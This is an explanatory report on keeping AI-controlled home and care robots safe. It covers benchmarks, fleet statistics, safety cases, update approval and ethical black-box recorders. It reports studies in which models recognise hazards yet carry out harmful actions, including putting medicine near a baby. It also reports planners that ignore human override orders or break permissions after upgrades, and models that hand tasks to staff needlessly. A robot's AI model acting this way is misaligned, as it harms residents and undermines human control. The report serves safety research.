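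If the spare distance starts above zero and the condition always holds, the spare distance can never become negative. This is mathematically guaranteed however strange the model's proposals are, but the guarantee relies on assumptions about people and the robot. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the filter predicts the smallest distance between the person and the robot during braking, assuming that the person's acceleration towards the robot stays constant. The margin C is meant to allow for jerkier movement. This seems reasonable for a factory worker, but a four-year-old who trips or doubles back would need a larger margin.

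The guarantee also depends on accurate perception. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) describes a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Its perception software misclassified the situation, and the planner pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. A monitor that checked only speed and road position would probably have approved the manoeuvre.

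Factories reduce this problem by placing sensors around the robot. Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, describe the method as relying on external observer systems built into the work area. At home, furniture can block the view of the robot's own sensors. Sharif (2026), in *Rethinking robotic safety*, proposes combining diverse, cheaper sensors and testing the whole system, instead of buying expensive safety-rated parts. Sharif founded the robot safety company 3Laws and has a commercial interest in the idea. It can work if the sensors fail for different reasons, but glare from a sunlit window may blind two cameras at once, and no combination of sensors on the robot's head can detect what is behind a sofa. A cautious filter could treat any hidden space as if a child might come out of it, but this would slow the robot down.

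Stopping a robot may be unsafe. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* describes PRISM, a monitor that researchers there developed with Siemens to warn a human operator when a humanoid may be unable to stop safely. The robot's fallback is to stand with both arms hanging down so that people can secure it and switch it off. The researchers used simulations to find when moving to that posture would be dangerous, since the robot may be on a slippery floor, close to people or holding something. The tea-carrying humanoid, for example, would spill a full mug as it lowered its arms. Siemens demonstrated PRISM on a robot a little over four feet tall. Yifan Sun, who led the project, suggests that robots could eventually use the monitor themselves to avoid risky states. The tea-carrying humanoid might then put the mug on a table before entering the busy part of the lounge.

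### Hazards that depend on meaning

Distance, speed and force do not show whether a drink is hot or whose pills are in a cup. Barez gives the example of pouring from a kettle, where the movement is the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Giving a resident her neighbour's medication may involve no fast movement or contact.

Makers can write rules for some of these hazards, such as "carry no hot liquid within two metres of a child". If the rules are written in a formal language, monitors can check a robot's plan against them. But *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that these monitors usually abort the task, and that they work poorly when something in the room makes a harmless request dangerous. Because nobody can list every such combination, developers also want the AI model to recognise hazards, with simpler systems underneath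 for avoiding collisions, as Google DeepMind describes in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025).

Google DeepMind tests this ability with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version. Two leading models of the time gave the desired answer to about 90% of its questions based on hospital injury reports, compared with 49% for random guessing.

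*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version of the test, ASIMOV-2.0. It has 319 written scenarios and 287 short generated videos, both based on reports from US emergency departments, and 164 images, each paired with a physical limit that the robot must respect. In one written scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the most likely injury, rate its severity and judge whether a proposed action would help. Human raters supplied the correct answers.

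GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the type of injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. Judging the effect of an action was harder, with a best score of 74%. Accuracy was lower on video than on text, with a gap of 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude. When choosing objects in images, models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Smaller models generally did worse, which is a problem because robots need fast models that can run on board.

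Those models are now more than a year old. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that this later Google DeepMind model can halt a humanoid when someone comes near and resume work once the area is clear. In a separate test of finding the key moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, its average error was 0.96 seconds, during which the boy would cover almost two metres. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so this ability is best used in addition to a fast monitor. The company has since released another version, which Parada (2026) presents in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as its most capable vision-language-action model.

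### Recognising a hazard and then acting anyway

A model that can identify a hazard may still cause the harm. In the RoboHarm benchmark of September 2026, three AI systems controlled real two-armed robots and were given five hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit safety refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task.

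*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether models recognise hazards and how they behave when given hazardous instructions. The researchers built 91 hazardous household scenes in a simulator, and 12 similar but safe ones. In one hazardous scene, the model is told to close a microwave, but a cat is in the path of the door. None of the hazardous tasks can be completed safely, so the model should decline. The researchers first asked twelve general-purpose vision-language models whether each instruction was risky, then gave the same models control of a simulated arm. The table shows the results for six of the models, as percentages of the hazardous instructions.

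| Model | Judged risky when asked | Refused when in control | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9 | 72.2 | 23.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 72.2 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9 | 59.3 | 31.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0 | 56.8 | 39.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6 | 12.8 | 63.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5 | 7.0 | 67.4 |

In the remaining cases, the model neither refused on safety grounds nor caused harm, often because it failed the task. Across all twelve models, harm was about twice as common when only the image revealed the danger (49.7%) as when the original instruction also stated it (25.2%). In nearly half of the harmful cases, the model's written reasoning never mentioned the victim or the hazard.

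The models did worst on poisoning tasks, which asked them to put a closed bottle of medicine or cleaner next to food or within reach of a baby or kitten. They did so 61.1% of the time and refused only 6.7% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 placed medicine next to a baby while taking care not to touch the baby, as one would expect from a system that treats safety as avoiding collisions.

Chang and colleagues also tested eight vision-language-action models, which almost never declined to act. They caused less harm mainly because they were bad at the tasks. After the researchers trained one of them, π0.5, on harmless versions of the actions, its harm rate rose from 19.0% to 34.6%. A clumsy robot can therefore pass a safety test and then become dangerous when an update improves its skills.

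The figures do not predict accident rates in homes, because the simulator checks whether the robot has created a dangerous arrangement, not whether anyone would be hurt. The researchers' standard instructions to the models also did not mention safety. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings cut the rate of harm from 37.4% to 30.4%. The reminder is easy to add, but the remaining rate is far too high for a robot that handles medication.

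### When the robot should ask for help

Many household tasks can be finished safely. For example, the robot can wait for a boy to pass or ask whose pills these are. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models choose the right one of six responses: proceed, refuse, ask for clarification, proceed with precautions, recover from a failure, or hand over to a person. To pass, a model must also identify the risk and propose a workable next step. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.1% of tasks based on a single image and 61.5% of those based on a sequence.

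Models sometimes ask for help unnecessarily and sometimes fail to ask when they need it. In the sequences, Claude Opus 5.5 handed 22.2% of recoverable failures to a person and tried to recover alone in 5.7% of the cases that needed a person. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, tried to recover alone in 84.9% of those cases. Cui and colleagues eliminated this error in a smaller model by training it on safety examples, but its share of unnecessary handovers rose from 7.1% to 55.6%. A robot that calls for help this often would soon exhaust care home staff, who might start ignoring it.

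Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark also covers requests for human help when a model is uncertain, according to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. But how uncertain should the robot be before it asks? A fixed threshold, such as 90% confidence, is unreliable because a neural network may be confident and wrong. A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the threshold from the model's past performance. Ren, Dixit and colleagues applied it to robots that plan with language models in *Robots that ask for help* (2023), which *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) cites. In its basic form, it works like this:

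1. The maker collects *n* example situations in which the right action is known.
2. For each example, the model gives every possible action a probability. The score is 1 minus the probability of the right action, so a high score means that the model did badly.
3. The maker chooses an acceptable error rate ε, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call this score *q*.
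4. In use, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one remains, it goes ahead. Otherwise it asks.

With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, *q* is the 90th score. If *q* is 0.82, the robot keeps actions with a probability of at least 0.18. Suppose the resident asks for her tea and there are two mugs on the counter. If the model gives 0.55 to the blue mug and 0.35 to the white one, the robot keeps both options and asks which mug is hers. If it gives 0.85 to the blue mug and 0.10 to the white one, the robot picks up the blue mug.

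The method guarantees that, at least 90% of the time, the actions the robot keeps include the right one. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which will keep more actions and ask more often. The right action must be on the model's list, so the list should include "none of these".

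However, the guarantee is an average over all requests. If one request in twenty concerns pills, a robot could be right 93% of the time about everything else and only 33% of the time about pills, and still average 90%. The maker can calibrate the robot separately on requests about pills and set a lower error rate for them, but a rate of one in a thousand requires at least 999 examples of such requests.

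The guarantee also weakens when the home differs from the calibration data. The maker may have recorded clear requests from healthy adults in bright kitchens, whereas the resident mumbles, calls her mug "the thing" and sits in a dim lounge. If the calibration examples do not cover a fifth of the situations in her care home, the guarantee falls from 90% to 0.8 × 90% = 72%, because it does not apply to that fifth. The robot may not ask for help more often in those situations, since a model can assign high confidence to unfamiliar input.

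Recalibrating with examples from the care home would help, but someone has to label the right action in each one. That may be difficult when, for example, a resident with dementia asks for tea but already has a full cup beside her, and perhaps wants company.

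## Reassessing risk after software updates and new evidence

Suppose the humanoid in the lounge brakes hard, misses the boy and spills some tea on the floor. The robot responds in a second or two, but over the following weeks its maker can check how often other robots of the same model have braked hard while carrying a hot drink. One spill may be bad luck, but sixty in a month suggest that the original risk assessment contained a mistake.

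This slower loop begins with reports of faults, injuries and near misses from every robot of the model. Engineers compare the reports with what they assumed before sale. In the earlier example, they assumed twelve two-minute trips with hot drinks in a ten-hour day. If care homes ask for thirty, carrying hot drinks takes up 10% of the robot's working time, which is above the 5% limit for "seldom" exposure. The safety function that slows the robot near people must then meet level *e* instead of *d*, which may require new hardware. Until that is ready, the maker can send out an update that limits the robot to twelve of these trips a day, and tell care homes why. It then checks new reports to see whether the change worked.

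### What injury-free hours can prove

The 3/*n* rule for test movements also works for hours of use. If serious injuries happen independently and at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Ten thousand robots working 8 hours a day for 30 days accumulate 2.4 million operating hours. If nobody is seriously injured in that time, the upper bound is 1.25 serious injuries per million hours. The same fleet works 29.2 million hours a year, so a month without a serious injury is compatible with up to about 36 a year. The true rate may be far lower, but finding out requires more operating hours. A fleet of a hundred robots, about the size of Navel's, would need more than eight years to accumulate as many hours as the larger fleet does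 in a month.

Many of the hours are also irrelevant to a particular hazard. If the robots carry hot drinks 4% of the time, only 96,000 of the fleet's hours involve that task. The upper bound on scalds is then about 31 per million hours of carrying, and children were probably nearby for only a small part of that time.

The calculation assumes that the maker hears about every serious injury. If it hears about only one in five, the bound becomes 3/(0.2*n), or 6.25 per million hours. Under-reporting is likely in homes, where a resident with dementia may forget what happened and a family may blame itself. Care staff may fear blame. Automatic reports help, but a robot that never detected the boy cannot report a near miss with him. A maker could compare its reports with the accident books of a sample of care homes to estimate roughly how many injuries it is missing.

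### How an update weakens the evidence

If the maker replaces the control model on day 31, the fleet's first 2.4 million hours apply only to the old model, so on a strict count *n* goes back to zero. Three days later, the fleet has 240,000 hours with the new model and the bound is 12.5 per million hours. A maker that installs a major update every 30 days would never get the bound below 1.25 per million hours, even after ten years without an injury.

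The strict count is too harsh for small changes. Records of battery faults remain useful if the update does not affect how the robot uses its battery. But the effects of an update can be hard to contain. Yang and colleagues point out that an error in an early stage changes the inputs to later ones, so a new speech recogniser may require fresh tests of what the arm does. Chang and colleagues found that a more skilful robot is not always safer.

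As a precaution, the maker can release the update to a few robots first. Five hundred robots together operate for 28,000 hours in a week. If the new version seriously injures someone once every 10,000 hours on average, the chance of at least one injury that week is 94%, so the maker would probably discover the problem before the other 9,500 robots had the update. If the rate is one per million hours, the chance is under 3%, and the trial would almost certainly not reveal the problem.

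Near misses can give an earlier warning than injuries because they are more common. Suppose the old version braked hard while carrying a hot drink 100 times per million hours. At the same rate, the new version would make about 50 such stops in its first 500,000 hours, and random variation would usually keep the number between 36 and 64. Ninety stops would clearly indicate a change. If there were no injuries in those hours, the maker could rule out only injury rates above six per million hours.

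### A safety case that stays current

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim, such as "this robot can serve hot drinks in care homes", into smaller claims that engineers can support with tests, calculations or records. UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles, requires a safety case. Its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers the vehicle's whole life and foreseeable misuse.

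UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which test the argument against experience. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Aaron Kane define an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. A camera's 1% miss rate is not an indicator under that definition if no one has set a threshold for an acceptable rate. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim is false and the maker has to revise the argument or the product.

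A home robot's safety case could use indicators like these, with thresholds chosen for illustration:

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are seldom exposed to hot drinks | Share of working time spent carrying them | 5% | Cap the number of trips |
| The robot detects people early enough to stop gently | Late detections per 1,000 trips | 2 | Lower the speed near doors and sofas |
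| Staff leave the lid on | Share of hot-drink trips without a lid | 1% | Design a lid that is easier to drink through |
| Someone answers when the robot asks for help | Share of calls unanswered after one minute | 10% | Reduce unnecessary calls |

Injury counts are harder to use. Koopman and Kane note that if a maker has budgeted for one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident does not prove the safety case wrong. It might be the one the budget allows for or part of a trend, and only the fleet's records can show which. For the robots, a budget of one serious injury per million hours allows for an average of 2.4 injuries in a month when the fleet operates for 2.4 million hours. Five or more would still occur by chance in about 10% of such months, so the count would become statistically convincing only at the sixth injury. Rather than wait that long, a maker should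 investigate every serious injury and focus most on indicators that can cross a threshold before anyone is hurt.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) similarly describes how fleet data lets engineers find a weakness and send out a fix before the weakness causes a loss. It also lists continuous updates as one of the things that can invalidate a safety case. An update sent to 10,000 robots overnight can introduce the same fault in all of them, so the maker should recheck the affected safety claims before each release.

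The first edition of UL 4600, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), used road vehicles as an example of a more general framework, and many of its prompts were expected to suit other autonomous systems. The basic method should therefore transfer to home robots, although someone would have to write new prompts about stairs, pets and confused residents. However, the testing company UL Solutions still treats the standard as one for cars. UL's *Applying Automotive AI Safety Lessons to Robotics and Automation* recommends safety cases for robotics but lists UL 4600 only under vehicles. It offers robot makers a different document, UL 3115, on the safety of AI products.

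Remote operation is a more serious gap. UL 4600 assumes that the vehicle drives without human supervision, and it does not cover how a human operator raises or lowers risk by driving or monitoring. When a 1X employee guides NEO through a chore, the operator's attention and network delay both affect safety, so 1X would need to add claims and indicators for them.

The committee behind UL 4600 is working on an annex with an example safety case. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Artificial Intelligence* (CPSC, 2026), the agency's staff planned to attend the committee's April meeting on the subject. An example for a home robot would be more useful to robot makers than another for a car. Speaking about devices that included household robots, Koopman told a conference in June that "everyone is struggling with the safety of these devices" (James, 2026).

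### Approving changes in advance

If every update required a full new assessment, makers would have a reason to delay safety fixes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this problem for medical devices that contain AI through the predetermined change control plan, described in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025). The maker submits the plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can carry out the planned changes without a new application for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some changes still require a new submission.

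According to a notice in the Federal Register (2024), the plan describes the intended modifications and the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and assesses their impact. For a robot's control model, the modifications might include retraining on new kinds of mug, better recognition of walking frames, and smoother braking. The plan should also specify which changes it does not cover. Handling medication, moving faster, serving a new group of users, replacing the whole model or making any change to the safety functions should require a new assessment.

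The method would set the tests and pass marks before engineers know the results. For example, the new model might have to carry a hot drink past a moving, child-sized dummy 3,000 times without spilling any on it. By the 3/*n* rule, that would put the spill rate below one in 1,000 under the test conditions. The model should also do no worse than the old one on each important hazard, because an average could hide worse performance around children if performance around furniture improved. The plan would then specify a trial on a few hundred robots, the near-miss rate that would stop the release, and how to restore the old version. The impact assessment would consider side effects, such as a smoother stop that needs more distance. Care homes should get a notice of what has changed before the update arrives.

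Few medical device makers use such plans so far. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that researchers found them for only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). For 72% of these 43 devices, the researchers found all four elements they looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, a notification plan and an impact assessment. Uptake may be low partly because the method is new.

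The FDA would not normally review a plan for a robot that only serves tea, since it is not a medical device. An independent testing body could review it instead, but much of the benefit is lost if the maker approves its own plan. The method also works best for narrow changes, because a maker can fairly easily specify in advance what better recognition of walking frames should achieve, but will find it much harder to predict what else a retrained vision-language-action model will do differently.

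### Testing upgrades, recovery and override

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, released in April, test whether people can keep control of a robot as conditions change. They define seven properties:

- using only authorised capabilities
- coping with degraded sensors and other changes during operation
- recovering from failures
- keeping to the rules in new settings
- staying safe after upgrades
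- responding to human override
- leaving a complete audit trail

The experiment used 125 scenarios in simulated kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms, with 25 each on authorisation, changing conditions, recovery, upgrades and override. In about a fifth of the scenarios, no action satisfied every rule.

The researchers compared four planners. The first, modelled on a system called SayCan, lets a language model propose actions and picks the most feasible. The second is designed only to complete the task. The third writes short programs to control the robot. The fourth, the governed planner, is the task-only planner with added checks on permissions, software versions and changing conditions, plus limits on recovery and a log. The table gives their results as percentages.

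| Planner | Noticed the upgrade | Broke permissions after it | Noticed the override | Obeyed it | Completed tasks, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan-style | 68 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 89.6 |
| Task-only | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 89.6 |
| Program-writing | 40 | 46.7 | 56 | 40 | 88.0 |
| Governed | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 69.6 |

The governed planner completed 52% of tasks in the override scenarios, while the other three completed 92% to 100%. Some of this difference is desirable, because a robot that obeys an order to stop will often leave its task unfinished. The governed planner scored only 0.32 out of 1 for adjusting its plans after an upgrade, but the other three scored zero. The two planners that ignored every override have a recorded response time of zero, so ranking the planners by speed would put them first.

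The four planners performed almost the same in the recovery scenarios. All got full marks for containing failures and calling for help appropriately, but completed only 44% to 48% of the tasks. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that these scenarios were not demanding enough, because blindly retrying rarely broke a rule.

The governed planner's success is not very surprising, because its added parts closely match what the benchmark measures. The researchers included the SayCan-style and program-writing planners partly to address this concern, but both are simplified imitations of the original systems. The researchers also wrote the rules that define a correct response, and have not shown that a high score predicts fewer incidents in real use. They did not test transferring rules to new settings or controlling whole fleets.

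The upgrade test omits an important case for home robots, in which a retrained control model keeps the same permissions but changes how the robot carries a mug. The test covers the announcement of a new version, a change to a permission and the withdrawal of a capability in the middle of a task, all of which a version checker can detect. Detecting a change in how the robot handles objects requires physical tests and fleet data.

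### Whether makers have the data

Fleet data are useful only if a maker can collect them, find the important events, and use those to improve tests and software. Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that sells data services, argues that humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving firms at this. He says self-driving firms spent billions and more than ten years building a loop for learning from every failure (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*). Cass thinks customers should ask to see such a loop, because a polished demonstration doesn't show how a robot handles rare and messy situations. iMerit would profit if makers agreed, and "a decade" is an estimate, but the request is reasonable.

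No maker seems to have answered Cass directly. Agility Robotics, which makes the warehouse humanoid Digit, accepts part of the argument. In OODA Loop's *Safety still the main hurdle for humanoid robot industry, says Agility CEO*, its chief executive, Peggy Johnson, says that safe work in open spaces needs massive real-time data analysis. The company has chosen to start in factories, and its co-founder Jonathan Hurst told Stacker that household humanoids are more than ten years away. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes protections the company is adding outside the robot for workplaces, including a handheld stop control and systems that give the robot information its own sensors cannot collect. These could prevent injuries in a supervised warehouse, but they do not provide data about homes.

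Humanoid makers can borrow some of the missing infrastructure. UL Solutions notes, for example, that the chip company NVIDIA has extended its safety framework for self-driving vehicles to robots. That may save years of engineering, but records of pedestrians at crossings are of little use for assessing the risk to a toddler reaching for a mug. Robot makers will have to collect that evidence in homes. Fortune's *Beyond the CES hype* (2026), a commentary by a robotics professor who also runs an AI startup, warns that early buyers will do much of the work of training the robots while paying for them. A thousand such buyers, using their robots eight hours a day, would need just over a year to lower the bound on serious injuries to one per million hours. This assumes that nobody is seriously injured, that any injury would have been reported, and that the maker releases no major update during that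 time.

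## Recording what the robot did

A maker can count hard stops across a fleet, or find out why one robot spilled tea beside a child, only if the robots recorded the relevant data. An event recorder is the device or software module that writes these records. Flight recorders, which aircraft have carried for decades, inspired the best-known proposal for event recorders in robots.

### The ethical black box

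In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that all robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously record sensor data and relevant parts of the robot's internal state. They argued that investigators need such a record to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public is unlikely to trust robots without one.

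A camera on the lounge ceiling could show that the robot braked late, but only a record of the robot's internal state could show whether it detected the boy late, or detected him early and underestimated the risk. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) claims that such a record would let an investigator discover "exactly why" a robot made an incorrect decision. That is plausible for the robots the paper discusses, which have a separate module for ethical reasoning, but too optimistic for a robot controlled by a learned policy with billions of weights.

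Five years later, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) published a first draft of a standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. It covers service robots designed to interact with people, which would include the tea-carrying humanoid. They chose the word "ethical" because they consider it irresponsible to deploy such robots without a recorder. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect how the robot moves. The researchers hope that the records will help engineers fix faults and let robots answer "Why did you just do that?" They concede in a footnote that answering this would break the one-way rule, because the robot would have to read its own recorder. Giving the robot a separate copy of the log might avoid this problem.

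### What the draft standard records

The draft has three types of record:

| Record | Number stored | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Meta data | One | The robot's name, version, serial number, maker and operator, a responsible person's contact details, and the recorder's name and version |
| Data data | One | How many robot data records there are, when the recorder wrote the oldest and newest, and where the next will go |
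| Robot data | As many as fit | Motor commands and actual positions, sensor readings, battery level, sound clips, camera stills, commands and replies, decisions, Wi-Fi status |

Each record ends with a checksum, a short code calculated from the contents. If a storage fault changes the record, the code no longer matches. The checksum offers little protection against deliberate tampering, because anyone who edits the record can calculate a new code. When the storage is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest robot data.

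The robot records each decision as a four-digit code and, optionally, a reason. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left and records code 0020 with the reason "obstacle detected". Makers or operators choose the codes, so an investigator needs their list to read the log.

Records can carry two times, one from the recorder's clock and one from the robot's, because the clocks may disagree. Suppose the robot's clock is 0.4 seconds slow and the robot starts braking 0.2 seconds after it detects the boy. An investigator who takes the detection time from the recorder and the braking time from the robot would conclude that it braked before it detected him. In an example log in the draft, a user's "Halt" and a later "Run" have the same time stamp to the millisecond, presumably because of a copying mistake. If a real log had the same error, an investigator would have to estimate from neighbouring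 records how long the robot had stood still.

By default, the recorder stores motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, a camera still every ten seconds or less often, and commands when they occur. These intervals may suit a small, slow robot, but a boy running at two metres per second would cover four metres between sensor records and at least 20 metres between pictures. For an incident lasting one second, the recorder has a 50% chance of storing a sensor record and at most a 10% chance of storing a picture. Makers can choose shorter intervals.

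A more serious weakness is that almost all the useful fields are optional. The only required fields in a robot data record are its type, size, date and time, the robot's own time, and a checksum, so a recorder could comply without storing any movements or decisions. The robot's version number is also optional and appears only in the single meta data record. If the maker changes that record after an update, all the older data will appear to come from the new version.

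The draft is also inconsistent about formats. It gives the checksum four characters in one table and eight in others, while the 64-bit code it calls for would need sixteen hexadecimal characters. A program that reads one maker's files might therefore fail to read another's, even if both makers followed the draft. In Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield acknowledges that the draft is incomplete and invites comments. The draft specifies the data and their format but not the hardware, so it does not require the recorder to survive a fall or a soaking.

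### Trials on small robots

Winfield began with the e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot, and described the recorder's code in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021). The recorder logged data from two motors, eight infrared sensors and the battery, along with a code for the robot's current decision. The goal was a software library for any robot, so that engineers would have to rewrite only the list of fields and the function that collects the data. By 2022, Winfield's team had built and tested several recorders, including one for MIRO, an animal-like robot.

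Neither post gives test results. The trials suggest that engineers can adapt one basic design to different small robots. The main reason for having a recorder is to help investigators find the cause of an accident, but the trials do not show whether investigators with the log succeed more often than those without it.

The e-puck is also an easy case because it makes a few simple decisions, such as "stop" or "turn left", and the programmer can write the reason for each rule next to it. A vision-language-action model has no written rules to annotate.

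### A sample entry from the lounge

The draft lets makers add up to 99 fields of their own, so a humanoid's maker could record much more. But if every maker adds different fields, investigators lose much of the benefit of a standard. A common set for humanoids would need to cover at least the items in this sample entry. In it, the robot has just detected the boy two metres away, and the distances come from the earlier stopping calculation.

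| Field | Sample value |
|---|---|
| Entry and task number | Entry 418206, task 0931 |
| Recorder time | 14 November 2026, 15:42:07.300 (UTC+1) |
| Robot time | 15:42:07.284 |
| Software | Control software 5.3.1, model fingerprint 9C41E07B, safety software 2.0.4 |
| Instruction received | "Bring me my tea", from the resident at 15:38:51 |
| Sensor summary | Person 2.00 m away, approaching at 2.0 m/s, probably a child (81%); mug at 68 °C, no lid; robot moving at 0.5 m/s |
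| Risk estimate | High; needs 1.83 m for a hard stop, 2.95 m for a gentle one |
| Action proposed by the model | Continue to the armchair |
| Action chosen | Hard stop |
| Safety functions activated | Separation monitor, which blocked the proposed action |
| Remote operator | None connected |
| Consent settings | Resident allows video of incidents; visitors not asked |

The software field includes a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights. Comparing fingerprints can show that two robots with the same version number are running different models, perhaps because one has adapted to its household. The safety software has its own version number because the maker may update it separately.

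The log should record each instruction in the words the robot recognised. If the resident mumbled "keys" and the robot recognised "tea", the error occurred before any planning. The log should also record who gave the instruction, because a care worker may have the authority to override a limit that a visitor cannot.

Separate fields for the proposed and chosen actions show that the model would have kept the robot walking and that a safety function stopped it. Without them, the maker might credit the model with a good decision and relax the monitor in the next update. The sensor summary, the risk estimate and these two actions form a simple decision trace, a record linking what the robot sensed to the options it considered and the action it chose. Finding out why the model proposed to continue requires further analysis.

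If a remote operator had been driving, the entry would need to show who the operator was, the latest command, and when the operator sent it and the robot received it. If a stop command took half a second to reach the robot, the operator may have reacted quickly but had a slow connection. The log should also show exactly when control passed from the robot to the operator and back.

Consent settings belong in the log because someone may change them later. The logged settings show what the resident had agreed to as of 15:42, and that nobody had asked the boy's mother for her consent.

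Even a complete entry contains only what the robot perceived. If the robot had mistaken the boy for a chair, the sensor summary would list a chair. To discover the mistake, an investigator would need the original images, which take up far more space.

### How much the robot has to store

Suppose the humanoid has four cameras, each producing 4 megabits of compressed video a second. Together they produce 16 megabits, or 2 megabytes, a second:

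2 MB × 3,600 seconds = 7.2 GB an hour

With short codes in place of words, an entry like the sample takes up about 500 bytes. If the robot writes ten a second, the log grows much more slowly:

10 × 500 bytes × 3,600 seconds = 18 MB an hour

The video needs 400 times as much space as the log. If the robot works ten hours a day, video would fill a 256 GB drive in less than four days, while the log would take almost four years. Uploading all the video would shift the storage problem to the maker, which would receive 720 terabytes a day from a fleet of 10,000 robots. Most of that video would show people's homes while nothing happened.

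A practical design keeps the compact log running all the time and saves video only around important events. The robot holds the last 30 seconds of video in a buffer, which it continually overwrites. When something triggers a recording, it saves those 30 seconds and the next 30, a total of 120 MB. Twenty such events a day take up 2.4 GB instead of 72 GB.

The buffer can also hold motor data that are too detailed for the continuous log. At 500 readings a second from each of thirty joints, with 8 bytes for each pair of commanded and actual positions, a minute of data takes up only 7.2 MB. These data would help an investigator see whether the robot braked before or after its wrist tilted the mug.

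Obvious triggers include hard braking, unexpected contact, a fall, an activated safety function, and a person ordering the robot to stop. But a trigger that depends on the robot's perception can fail when that perception fails. If the robot never detects the boy, it doesn't brake, and if it splashes him without touching him, it may not register an incident. In that case, thirty seconds later it starts to overwrite the video that would have shown its mistake. The compact log survives, but it doesn't record that a child was in the lounge.

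Makers can reduce this risk with triggers that do not rely on recognising people, such as a scream or a sudden drop in the mug's weight. They can also have the robot record when something expected fails to happen. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, explicitly counts such a failure as an event. If the humanoid is supposed to slow down near the sofa, passing it at full speed should trigger a recording even if nobody seems to be there.

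Some harm is discovered only after a 30-second buffer has been overwritten. For example, a robot may leave pills beside the wrong cup at noon, and a care worker may not find them until six. A second buffer could keep low-quality video from one camera for a whole day. Ten hours of video at 0.5 megabits a second takes up 2.25 GB, which is easy to store, but residents may reasonably object to being filmed all day. A button that saves the current buffer would also help when a care worker sees something the robot has missed.

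Triggers can be too sensitive as well. If the robot has 12 GB for saved events, it can store a hundred. At twenty a day, the space fills in five days, and a week of harmless stops could erase the recording of an injury. The robot should therefore protect serious events from overwriting and warn the maker or care home when space is running out. It should also keep the buffer in memory that survives a power cut, because a humanoid may lose power when it falls, which is when investigators most need the recording.

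It is easier to trigger a recorder in a car than in a household robot, because a crash usually produces a violent change in speed, while a scald or a wrong pill produces no jolt. Event data recorders in cars typically keep a few seconds of data on speed, braking and similar measures. IEEE published a standard for them in 2004 and revised it in 2021. According to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the simple recorders in driverless cars showed what went wrong but not why. *Crash Tracker* describes newer IEEE guidelines that call for a dedicated automated-driving recorder in cars that can drive themselves but may need a human to take over. After an incident in such a car, it can be unclear whether the person or the software was in control, and the same is true of a humanoid robot with a remote operator.

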